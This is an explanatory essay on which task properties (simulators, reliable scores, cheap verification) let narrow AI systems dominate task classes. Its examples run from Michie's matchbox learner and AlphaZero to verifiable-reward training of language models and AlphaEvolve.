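# Which task properties let narrow AI systems fully dominate a class of tasks

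## What it means for an AI system to dominate a class of tasks

For about twenty years, no human has been able to compete with the best chess-playing programs, called engines. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The last known human win against a top engine under normal tournament conditions came in November 2005, and a year later Deep Fritz beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2. In March 2026 the technology news site TechSpot put the rating of Stockfish, the leading engine, at about 3653, nearly 800 points above Magnus Carlsen's highest rating. Under chess's Elo rating system, a player with a lead of *d* points should score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, so a lead of 800 predicts about 99 points in 100 games. The comparison is rough because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines, but nobody disputes that the best engines are stronger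 than any human.

Programs came to dominate Go and shogi as they had chess, but the same methods have not come to dominate most paid work. Researchers used to argue that serious progress on chess would produce techniques useful for real-world problems. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber recalled that argument in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) and answered it with "well, no". Forecasters would like to know which properties of chess let programs win so completely, and which other tasks share them, so that they know where to expect the next such win. But they often mean different things by "dominate" and "task", and some of their disagreement goes away once those words are defined.

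### The basic terms, from tic-tac-toe to chess

Tic-tac-toe is simple enough to illustrate nearly all of these terms. A state is everything about the game that affects what can happen next, which here means the marks on the nine squares and whose turn it is. An action is a move. A transition is the step from one state to the next after a player acts. The score is a number that measures how good the outcome was, such as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Researchers call it the reward when a system trains on it. A policy is the rule a player uses to choose an action in each state, and it may involve chance.

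In 1961 the British researcher Donald Michie built a policy out of matchboxes. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) describes the machine, which had one box for each of the 287 essentially different positions that the opening player can face. Each box held coloured beads, with one colour for each available move. To make a move, the operator found the box that matched the board, shook it, and read off the colour of the bead that rolled to the front.

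An empty board has only three distinct opening moves (corner, edge and centre), and the first box started with four beads for each, so each had a one in three chance. After each game, the operator adjusted every box the machine had used, removing the bead it had played after a loss, adding one bead of that colour after a draw, and adding three after a win. If the machine opened its first game in the centre and won, the centre beads went from 4 out of 12 to 7 out of 15, and the chance of that opening rose from 33% to 47%. If it lost, the chance fell to 3 in 11, or 27%.

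This is reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trying actions and making those that led to higher scores more likely. Nobody tells the machine which moves are good. It gets only one result, at the end of the game, which has to count for or against three or four separate moves. Michie put fewer beads in the boxes for later positions, down to one of each colour, so that a defeat changed the last moves most, because they were most likely to have caused it.

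The matchboxes were slow because a person had to play the other side. Michie then had a Pegasus 2 computer play both sides at about a game a second. When both sides learned at once, this was an early form of self-play, in which a system trains on games against copies of itself. After a few hundred games, both sides were playing at near-expert level. Such a program needs a simulator, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state, so the system can practise without the real thing. A simulator can reproduce a board game exactly but only approximates a robot's physical environment, and engineers call the resulting loss of performance in the physical world the sim-to-real gap.

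A verifier does less than a simulator. It accepts, rejects or grades a proposed answer. To confirm that noughts has won a finished game of tic-tac-toe, a verifier only has to check eight lines and doesn't need to be able to play. How hard verification is depends on the question. A program can check whether a chess position is checkmate almost instantly, but no known method can quickly check that a given opening move is the best one.

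Search means looking ahead through possible actions and their results before choosing one. In tic-tac-toe, it can run to the end of every possible game, since there are at most 9! = 362,880 orders in which to fill the board. Chess has far too many continuations for that. Deep Fritz could evaluate eight million positions a second and still had to stop partway through each line of play and estimate which side was better off. Chess also has too many positions for anyone to build a matchbox for each one. Modern engines instead use a neural network, an adjustable mathematical function that can give sensible outputs for positions that did not appear in its training. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program of 2017, combined such a network with search and self-play.

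Schaul and colleagues define a game in almost these terms, as a formal system with rules, whose possible outcomes have different values, and in which an agent can affect the outcome by acting on full or partial knowledge of the state. When that knowledge is partial, the game has hidden information, meaning facts that affect the outcome but that some player cannot see, such as an opponent's cards in poker. Chess and tic-tac-toe have no hidden information.

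### Four claims inside one word

"Dominating" a task can mean that a system plays better than people, plays perfectly, has no opponent who can find a way to beat it, or has taken over the work. People switch between these meanings fairly often, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Superhuman play means reliably beating the best humans in normal play. In chess the margin is so wide that ordinary games no longer measure it, so enthusiasts have turned to handicaps. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, has offshoots that start without some of their pieces. In November 2025, one of them gave up a rook in 31 slow games against strong club players and masters, winning 18, drawing 8 and losing 5, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). In blitz, where each side has only a few minutes, the same bot had 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses against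 grandmasters from the world's top fifty. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players alive, lost 14 to 2 in a blitz match in which the engine started without a knight, according to grandmaster Larry Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

These numbers depend heavily on the time control. The bots' operator, who wrote up the Jerusalem event for Leela Chess Zero, estimated the difference between fast and slow play at rook odds to be about 600 rating points. Calling a system "superhuman" is therefore always a claim about particular conditions and opponents, even when, as in ordinary chess, the margin is so large that nobody bothers to state them.

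Perfect play means choosing a best action in every possible state. Depending on the game, this can be easier or far harder than superhuman play. People can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly with a little practice, so a perfect tic-tac-toe program is not superhuman, according to Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*. In chess, Stockfish is superhuman but still makes errors. It has won the Top Chess Engine Championship twelve seasons in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. But a chess column in The Spectator Australia described a game, from a match Stockfish won, in which it evaluated a position as a practically certain win for White when Leela had already found a defence.

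We can only guess how far chess engines are from perfect play. Friedel (2026), a co-founder of the chess publisher ChessBase, argued in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* that ratings must have a ceiling. If chess is a draw with best play, then beyond a certain strength a player can always steer the game to a draw, and a stronger opponent can't gain points. Friedel estimated the ceiling at around 4000. Many people believe that chess is a draw, but nobody has proved it. By contrast, Arbital lists checkers as a game that computers have played perfectly since 2007.

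Arbital also defines an intermediate grade, "efficient", at which human advice no longer improves the machine's play. It dates this in chess to around 2016, when teams of a human and an engine began to lose to engines alone, though it acknowledges that its evidence is thin. An efficient engine can still make mistakes, but none that a human could correct.

Exploitability is how much an opponent who knows a policy's weaknesses can gain against it. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a policy's exploitability is *v* − *w*, where *v* is the score that perfect play guarantees and *w* is the policy's score against the opponent that does best against it. Suppose a tic-tac-toe policy plays perfectly except in one position, where it always fails to block. Opponents who move at random will rarely reach that position, so the policy's average score against them will be high.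 An opponent who knows about the flaw and can steer the game to that position wins every time. Perfect play guarantees a draw (0) and this policy loses (−1), so its exploitability is 1, the same as that of a policy that loses to everyone.

Michie's program had a similar problem. When one side learned against random moves, it did not become infallible in either of two trial runs. Michie thought this was probably because the rewards and punishments were too strong, so the machine settled too early on conclusions that it never fully corrected. Opponents can learn too. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize, offered in March 2026, for the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games against an engine that gave up its queen in exchange for a knight. Several grandmasters failed. Jeffery Xiong had a losing record on the first day but ended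 20 to 14 ahead, and he credited earlier practice against a related bot. His result suggests that a few games against newcomers are a poor guide to what a prepared opponent can do, though it is weak evidence of how exploitable engines are in ordinary chess, because this one played without its queen.

Whether an AI system replaces the people who do a task depends on economics as much as on skill. Chess engines have been superhuman for two decades, yet people still play chess professionally. TechSpot wrote that Stockfish can easily beat Carlsen but "it cannot replace him". In November 2026, Gukesh Dommaraju and Javokhir Sindarov were about to play for the world title (ChessBase, *Chess by the Numbers*, 2026). That August, the ten players at the Sinquefield Cup in Saint Louis shared a prize fund of $475,000 (ChessBase, *Sinquefield Cup*, 2026).

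Chess players are unusually safe from being replaced by AI because spectators pay to watch people play, so their example may not carry over to work like filling in invoices, which hardly anyone would pay to watch. A system can also replace workers without outperforming them, since an employer may buy one that does worse than a good worker if it costs a hundredth as much.

### One task, a task class and a job

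A task is a single problem with a starting point and a score, such as winning a game of chess from the usual position. A task class is a set of tasks that share their rules, interface and kind of score. Two-player board games with no hidden information, such as chess, Go, shogi and tic-tac-toe, are one such class.

A job combines tasks, usually from several classes, and the person doing it decides which of them to do and is responsible for the result. TechSpot's account of professional chess describes a range of such tasks. Players check openings with an engine and memorize the first 10 to 20 moves. Some deliberately pick a slightly inferior line because the opponent will not have studied it. Peter Leko, a former challenger for the title, also commentates, and Jan Gustafsson trains other players. Carlsen gave up defending the world title for lack of motivation and now promotes a version of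 chess with shuffled starting positions. Of these tasks, engines dominate only the choice of the strongest move.

A narrow system is an AI system built or trained for one task class and of no use outside it. Some narrow systems cover only part of a class. In chess, for example, volunteers trained separate networks for games that start with a piece missing. A general model is a single trained model that people use across many unrelated task classes. Large language models, which produce text and computer code, are the main example. Saying that AI dominates a whole class can mean either that one trained system wins at every task in the class or that the same training method, applied separately to each task, produces a winning system each time.

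### The properties that recur in the debate

Schaul and colleagues listed the features that make games good test beds for AI, among them simple rules, a natural score and speed. A computer can play some board games millions of times a second. Physical robotics, in their judgement, fell short on all three, and natural language on the first two. Six properties come up again and again in the later argument:

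- Known rules: the builders can write down exactly what each action does, so the simulator is cheap and makes no mistakes.
- Cheap repetition: a failed attempt costs next to nothing, and the system can make millions of them.
- A reliable score: the number the system trains on measures what people want, whereas a proxy score only stands in for it and can come apart from it.
- Nothing hidden: every player sees the whole state.
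- A short wait for the score: the result arrives soon after the actions that caused it, which makes it easier to tell which of them deserve the credit.
- No dependence on human behaviour: success does not turn on how particular people react, so the simulator does not have to imitate them.

Go had all six properties in 2011, when Schaul and colleagues wrote that programs were "nowhere near competitive" with the best human players. By 2017, programs had overtaken them.

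## The view that a simulator and a reliable score are enough

Some forecasters think two of those six properties explain nearly all of AI's dominance. In their account, AI can win at strategy games as a class because a computer can calculate the state that follows any move and can reliably score a finished game by who won, which is exactly what the players care about. A developer with such a simulator and score can let a system practise until it beats everyone, then do the same for the next game.

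### Games first, then robots, then people

This is a strong claim because it covers whole classes of tasks. Its proponents expect AI systems to become narrowly superhuman at every role in a class and take it over entirely. They count both board games and real-time video games among the classes that AI can already win. They think every human player would already be redundant if playing strategy games had direct economic value, as loading a truck does. The score can come late as long as it is reliable. In chess, for example, the result may take a hundred moves to arrive, but nobody disputes it.

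Many real-world tasks lack such a score. The proponents themselves give the example of a self-driving car that reaches its destination but does more damage to its components than the ride was worth. Suppose the fare is $20 and the damage is $50. A system trained on fares would record a gain of $20 for a trip that lost its owner $30. The builders could subtract the damage from the score, but only if sensors can detect it or a model can predict it, and some wear doesn't show until long after the trip.

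The proponents therefore expect narrow AI systems to dominate robot manipulation second, after games. This prediction is limited to cases where engineers can model the machine and its surroundings reasonably accurately and can reliably estimate how well each manipulation went. The proponents think most industrial and manual work meets these conditions. They also think that once AI systems start to dominate this class, they will quickly dominate all of it, because a general solver for part of it will handle the rest. They place tasks that involve people last, because nobody can simulate a person the way engineers simulate rigid objects, and they give no date for these tasks.

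The order is plausible, but the two conditions alone don't establish it. Go met both in 2011, when programs still played it badly. The conditions at best identify the tasks open to this kind of training, and when AI comes to dominate each one must depend on something else, such as progress in learning methods and hardware. The claim that most manual work has a score anyone can estimate reliably is also empirical, and the car example counts somewhat against it.

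Proponents also expect that once a system is robust, handles the whole task and costs less than a worker, firms that refuse it will go broke and countries that forbid it will fall behind. Critics answer that regulators don't bear those losses themselves and do hold back useful technologies, such as nuclear power. Proponents reply that nuclear power was never cheap enough to count as an example. In either case, a system could be able to take over a class of work long before anyone allowed it to.

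### What Hassabis adds and leaves out

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and head of DeepMind, gave a similar list in his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024). He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He said that a suitable problem for AI has a massive combinatorial search space, a clear objective function (the score), and lots of data or an accurate and efficient simulator, or both. A combinatorial search space is the set of all the ways a series of choices can combine, and its size multiplies with each further choice.

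Another property is the size of the search space. Go has about 10^170 possible positions, while *Learning to Play* (2026) gives 10^71 for shogi and 10^47 for chess. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, Hassabis said that Go has too many positions for brute force ever to find the best move. AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program, instead learned which moves were plausible and examined only the most promising lines of play.

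A vast search space doesn't make a task easier. Tic-tac-toe meets both of the forecasters' conditions but has a small search space, and a short program can play it perfectly without learning anything. Hassabis's criterion identifies problems where learning is worthwhile because simpler methods fail.

He also accepts data in place of a simulator, which extends the view to problems that nobody can simulate well. AlphaFold, for example, learned from protein structures that biologists had determined by experiment. In the conversation with Manyika, he loosened the requirement further by allowing a simulator that the system learns for itself. Other researchers argue that no simulator is needed if answers are easy to check.

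Hassabis's list does not require the score to be reliable. An objective can be clear and still be the wrong one, as the taxi fare is. In his own examples, winning a game and minimising the free energy of a natural system, the score can hardly differ from the goal. He was describing how DeepMind chooses projects that suit "the AI techniques we have today", and he also looks for problems whose solution would have a huge impact. He says that a lot of problems fit his list, but he does not claim that AI will dominate all of them or any whole class of them, and he does not predict an order.

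Neither list mentions hidden information, and neither mentions opponents. Both matter a good deal to how DeepMind's game programs work.

### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in Seoul in 2016. Lee had thought AlphaGo was a machine that calculated probabilities, but he changed his mind after its 37th move in the second game, which went far against human practice: "Surely AlphaGo is creative" (quoted in a summary by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018, in *AlphaZero*). AlphaGo first learned from a database of games, according to *Learning to Play*. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, had only the rules of Go and some symmetries of the board (*Truth From Zero?*, a 2017 blog post). AlphaZero followed in December, without the symmetries, and also played chess and shogi.

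AlphaZero is a good test of the two-condition view because its builders gave it little besides a simulator and a score. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) list all the knowledge of each game that they gave AlphaZero. It had the rules, a network whose inputs and outputs matched the grid of the board, the typical number of legal moves, and a maximum length for chess and shogi games, after which the game counted as a draw. It had no human games, opening theory or table of piece values.

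AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and produces two outputs. One is a probability for each possible move, *P*, which is a first guess at what to play. The other is a value, *v*, between −1 and +1, which predicts the final result for the player whose turn it is. In chess, *P* covers 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program uses the rules to set the probabilities of illegal moves to zero. Before training, the network's parameters are random, so both outputs are useless.

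The search improves on the first guess by looking ahead. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before every move. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a path through positions the search has already examined until it reaches a new one. The network evaluates the new position, and the program passes that value back along the path, updating the average value of every move on it. The program reverses the value's sign at each turn because a position that is good for one player is equally bad for the other.

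At each step along the path, the program has to pick which move to follow. It picks the one with the highest total of

*Q* + *C* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

as *AlphaDDA* (2021) sets out. *Q* is the average value of the simulations that have gone through the move so far, *n* is their number, *N* is the number of visits to the position as a whole, and *C* is a constant. Everything after *Q* is an exploration bonus. It is large for moves that the network thinks likely but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as the visits add up. As *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) explains, the rule balances moves that have done well against moves that deserve more of a look.

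*Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) gives a formula for the original program in which *C* grows with the logarithm of the number of visits, but the increase is only about 0.04 over a search of 800 simulations.

Suppose a position has three legal moves, the search has run 16 simulations from it, and *C* is 2. The square root of 16 is 4, so the bonus for move A is 2 × 0.6 × 4 / 12, or 0.40.

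| Move | Network's probability *P* | Visits *n* | Average value *Q* | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 11 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The 17th simulation follows B because, although A has the better average, the search has visited A 11 times and B only four. Suppose the simulation reaches a new position that the network rates at +0.75 for the player choosing between A, B and C. B's four earlier visits added up to 1.00, so its average is now 1.75 / 5, or 0.35. The three bonuses all happen to be 0.41, so B leads A by 0.76 to 0.71 and the next simulation follows B again. If the network had rated the new position at −0.75, B's average would have dropped to 0.05 and the search would have returned to A.

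After 800 simulations, the visits might be 240 for A, 520 for B and 40 for C. In a match, AlphaZero plays the most visited move, here B. A move can have a high average by luck after two or three visits, but it gets hundreds of visits only if its average stays high. In training, AlphaZero picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, so it would play B 65% of the time. It also adds some noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search so that games vary.

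### How the network learns from the result

The visit counts are also a lesson for the network. The network's first guess was 60% for A, 30% for B and 10% for C, and the search, having looked ahead, came out at 30%, 65% and 5%. AlphaZero stores the position together with those search proportions, written *π*. When the game ends, the program scores it under the rules as *z* (+1, 0 or −1) and attaches that result to every position in the game from the point of view of the player to move. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, *θ*, to reduce the loss

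*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *P* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

where the sum runs over the moves. The first term penalises a wrong prediction of the result. If the network gave the position above a value of 0.2 and the player went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. After a defeat it would be 1.44. The middle term penalises first guesses that differ from what the search found. It is 1.05 for the example and would fall to 0.79, its minimum, if the network's probabilities matched the search exactly. The last term keeps the parameters from growing too large, and *c* controls how much that matters.

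Michie's matchboxes had to learn everything from a single result at the end of the game. AlphaZero's score is just as delayed, but the delay hurts it less because it also learns from the search proportions. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) points out that these are available as soon as each search finishes, before the game has a result. A long wait for the score is less of a problem when a simulator lets the system look ahead in the meantime.

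The search by Silver and colleagues used the simulator constantly, applying the game's rules to work out the position after each move and to detect when a game had ended. It used the score far less often. Each training game was scored once, at the end, and whenever a simulation reached a finished game, the true result replaced the network's estimate. Learning starts from these true results, because the network's values are noise at first. The network can learn from finished games to recognise positions that are nearly won or lost. The search can then aim for those positions from a few moves further back, and so on towards the opening.

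AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess. If the average game lasted 100 turns, it ran about 3.5 trillion simulations to get 44 million final results. A single robot that needed one minute per attempt would take about 84 years to make 44 million attempts, even without looking ahead. The simulator therefore has to be fast as well as accurate, and Hassabis's word "efficient" improves on the argument that a simulator and a reliable score are enough.

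### What AlphaZero achieved

In their December 2018 journal paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained AlphaZero using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips (TPUs) to generate games and 16 newer TPUs to train the networks. Training took about nine hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours, the shogi champion Elmo after two hours, and the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee after 30 hours. Repeated runs gave similar results.

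AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none in its first match against Stockfish, in 2017. Chess programmers complained about the conditions, and their complaints seem justified. According to *Truth From Zero?*, Stockfish had to spend one minute on every move, whether it was critical or obvious, had very little memory for the number of processor threads it used, and played without its usual library of openings and tables of perfect endgame play.

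The 2018 rematch addressed several of these objections. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds a move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the engine world championship. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost six and drew the rest, for a score of about 57%. That is a lead of roughly 50 Elo points, compared with 100 in the first match. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and a version that used a strong opening library. The hardware still wasn't strictly comparable, because Stockfish couldn't use TPUs. In shogi, AlphaZero won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, and in Go it won 61% against AlphaGo Zero.

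AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, and it still won the match when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. This is partly because its network steers the search towards promising moves. Silver and colleagues suggested that AlphaZero also benefits from averaging many evaluations, because their errors tend to cancel. Traditional engines assume best play by both sides and carry a single evaluation back to the current position, along with any large error in it.

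The range of games AlphaZero mastered matters more to the two-condition view than its margins of victory. Programs had beaten the best human chess players long before, but they relied on knowledge that grandmasters and programmers had put in by hand, and none of it carried over to Go. AlphaZero used the same algorithm and network design for chess, shogi and Go with almost no adjustment. *Learning to Play* calls it the first program to show that a system can be both general and strong. "General" here describes the method, since DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network can't play shogi. Silver and colleagues wrote that systems that master a skill to a very high standard often fail when the task changes slightly.

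So there is good evidence that a simulator and a reliable score were enough in three games, given a learning algorithm of this kind and thousands of chips. But chess, shogi and Go also all have exactly two players, who both see the whole board, and one wins what the other loses. We can't tell from these games whether the method would work without those features, and there are reasons to think it depends on them. For example, the search has to start from a known state, and a poker or Stratego player doesn't know the full state of the game.

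### Where the opponents come from

The rules of chess determine the board after AlphaZero's own move, but not which move the opponent plays next. A program that simulates only the board therefore lacks the opponent's moves, which are half the game. The two-condition argument's premise that a computer can calculate each next state doesn't account for these moves. AlphaZero generates them through self-play, using its latest network for both sides.

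Self-play also keeps the opponent at the right strength, because a copy of the current network is always about equal to the learner and improves at the same rate. Games against a much weaker or much stronger player teach very little, because the result is nearly always the same whatever moves the learner tries. If draws are left aside and a player wins with probability *q*, the variance of a result scored +1 or −1 is 4*q*(1 − *q*), which is 1 between equals and 0.04 for a player who wins 99% of the time. Once AlphaGo Zero had overtaken everyone else, no human could have been an equal opponent for it, and *Truth From Zero?* observed that its tutor was then the best player in the world, itself.

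In two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, there is a reason to expect a system that gets better against itself to get better against other opponents too. There is no such reason in general. Write *u*(*x*, *y*) for the average score of policy *x* against policy *y* when they take turns to move first. Because the game is zero-sum, *u*(*y*, *x*) = −*u*(*x*, *y*), and any policy scores 0 on average against itself. Suppose self-play produces a policy *x* that no other policy can beat, so that *u*(*y*, *x*) is at most 0 for every *y*. Then *u*(*x*, *y*) is at least 0 for every *y*, so *x* breaks even or better on average against every possible opponent, including those it has never played. Real training may stop short of such a policy, and superhuman programs can keep weaknesses that a determined opponent finds. But when one copy exploits a weakness in the other,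 the other's score falls by as much as its own rises, so training pushes towards removing the weakness.

This reasoning fails without the zero-sum condition. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road, and both drivers score +1 if each keeps to their own left or each keeps to their own right, and −1 otherwise. Two copies of a system that practise together might settle on the left. They would then score +1 every time, and neither could improve by changing. But either copy would score −1 every time on a road where people keep to the right. It would fail there even though the simulator was exact and the score was reliable, because success depends on what other drivers do and the system practised only with a copy of itself.

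This complicates the argument's forecast, which puts tasks that involve people last because nobody can simulate people. Chess against Magnus Carlsen involves a person, but AlphaZero would need no model of him, because good play in a two-player zero-sum game holds up whatever the opponent does. Sales and teaching are different because the results depend on how particular people respond, and a system's practice against copies of itself is a poor substitute for knowing that.

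## The view that cheap checking of answers is enough

A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute by looking for repeated digits. Some researchers think this gap between finding an answer and checking it predicts which tasks AI will dominate, whether or not the task has a simulator. If a computer can grade answers quickly, a system can keep trying until it produces good ones.

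In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei turned this idea into a forecast. His "verifier's law" says that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task suitable:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
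- Fast: checking a solution takes a few seconds at most.
- Scalable: a computer can check many solutions at once.
- Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks how good the solution really is.
- Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions to a problem instead of only accepting or rejecting them.

He expects AI to solve any solvable problem with all five properties "in the next few years". His main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he says a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison.

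The fifth property matters more to the forecast than the short version of the law suggests. For example, a random 20-character password has a solution, and a computer can check each guess instantly, but there are about 4 × 10^39 possibilities, and trying them all at a trillion a second would take about 10^20 years. A guess with 19 correct characters fails exactly as a guess with none does, so the system can't tell when it is getting closer. Either the password is a counterexample to the law, or "solvable" means solvable in a reasonable time, in which case the law covers fewer tasks than it seems to. Wei notes that most benchmarks only mark answers right or wrong, but that averaging over many questions still gives a continuous score. That helps someone training a model on thousands of questions, but it doesn't help with guessing a single password.

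Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in *Verifiability* in November 2025. Earlier computers automated work that people could specify step by step, such as bookkeeping. Karpathy thinks AI automates work that people can verify, because a neural network can practise it. He says the task must be resettable (the system can start a new attempt), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automated process can score each attempt). On tasks that fail these conditions, AI has to rely on imitating people or on skills that happen to carry over from other training, and Karpathy expects progress to lag.

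Neither list includes a model of the world as a condition. A system that writes a proof or a computer program only produces text, and the verifier checks the finished text. This view therefore covers mathematics and software, which the argument from strategy games left out. The two views still overlap more than they seem to, because a simulator is often the only easy way to check an answer. Grading a chess strategy requires playing it against opponents, and grading a robot's grip requires having it lift something. Karpathy's first two conditions also cover much of what a simulator provides. Surgery doesn't meet them, because a hospital can score the outcome of an operation but can't return the patient to the starting condition and repeat it thousands of times.

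### Practising on questions with known answers

The main way to use easy checking in training is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a method applied to large language models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that a training recipe called Tülu 3 introduced the term and that the Chinese company DeepSeek popularised the method.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break a round of training into four steps. The model writes several answers to the same question. A program scores each answer, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The trainer then compares each score with the rest of the group:

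*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Here *r*ᵢ is the score of answer *i*, and *A*ᵢ, its "advantage", measures how much better it did than the others. Finally, the trainer changes the model's parameters, *θ*, by

Δ*θ* = *η* × (1/*G*) × Σ *A*ᵢ ∇ log *π*(*y*ᵢ | *x*)

where *G* is the number of answers, *η* sets the size of the step, and *π*(*y*ᵢ | *x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y*ᵢ to question *x*. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to move the parameters to make that answer more likely. The trainer moves in that direction for answers with a positive advantage and the opposite way for the rest. Researchers call this group relative policy optimization.

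Suppose the model writes 16 answers and four are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is +3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every score equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that question.

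AlphaZero had a network that predicted the result of the game. This method has no such network, because it estimates the expected score from the other answers to the same question. The drawback, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is that trainers usually draw far more answers per question than with older methods, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on the other answers it is compared with.

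*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the best-known results. DeepSeek took a model that had learned only to predict text and trained it on questions in mathematics, programming and logic, having it write 16 answers to each. A program compared final answers in mathematics with a key and ran code on prepared test cases. The model also earned reward for using the required format, but nobody graded its reasoning. DeepSeek also limited the size of each update and penalised drift from a reference copy of the model to keep training stable.

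Over 10,400 steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers to each question. The model also began to write longer solutions and recheck its own steps without being shown how. But DeepSeek found the gains limited in broader areas such as writing, where it had no answer key.

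The starting figure of 15.6% matters as much as the final one. AlphaZero could begin with random moves because some random games end with a winner. Random text almost never contains the answer to a competition problem, so RLVR needs a model that already gets some answers right. Rad and colleagues show that if the chance of a correct answer starts at exactly zero, training leaves it there. A very small chance is not much better in practice, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts produces a correct answer in only 1.6% of groups of 16.

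Rad and colleagues conclude that RLVR can strengthen lines of reasoning the model already has but can't reliably take it beyond them. I think this overstates the method's limits, because their equations model one question at a time and leave out the possibility that practice on easier questions enables the model to solve harder ones.

 Even so, neither Wei's list nor Karpathy's mentions the starting model, and without a good enough one, a perfect verifier has nothing to reward.

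### Guessing and checking on a single problem

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent for scientific and algorithmic discovery (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*), uses a verifier without training the language model. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. The system keeps a population of scored computer programs and gives some of the better ones to a language model, which writes altered versions. An evaluator, usually supplied by the user, runs and scores the new programs, and the best become the starting points for the next round.

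One of their examples is to join 50 points with as many lines as possible without making any triangles or loops of four. A conventional search would add or remove one line at a time and keep the changes that helped. Asking a language model to make each change would take far too much computation, so in its usual mode AlphaEvolve evolves programs that do the searching. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best arrangement so far, and is scored on the best arrangement it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore produce a program that quickly tries millions of arrangements.

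Wei calls this a very clever form of guess-and-check and gives the example of fitting 11 hexagons with sides of length 1 into the smallest possible hexagon. The problem has all five of his properties. A computer can quickly check whether the hexagons overlap and can check many arrangements at once, and the side length of the outer hexagon is both the score and what people want to reduce. According to R&D World, AlphaEvolve cut the record from about 3.943, set in 2015, to 3.931, an improvement of 0.3%.

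Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported results on more than 50 open mathematical problems. The system matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and beat it in 20%. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best method since 1969 had needed 49. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and it sped up one calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut their training time by 1%.

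By May 2026, the applications had spread well beyond mathematics. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes using the system to improve a neural network that plans the flow of power through electricity grids. The share of cases in which the network found a workable plan rose from 14% to over 88%. The logistics company FM Logistic improved its routes by 10.4% over an already heavily optimised solution.

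These results strongly support the checking view, and Georgiev and colleagues also give direct evidence for Wei's fifth property. In a problem about cylinders that must all touch each other, a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than a count of touching pairs would have, because it rewarded arrangements that were nearly right. AlphaEvolve sometimes struggled on problems without a smooth score.

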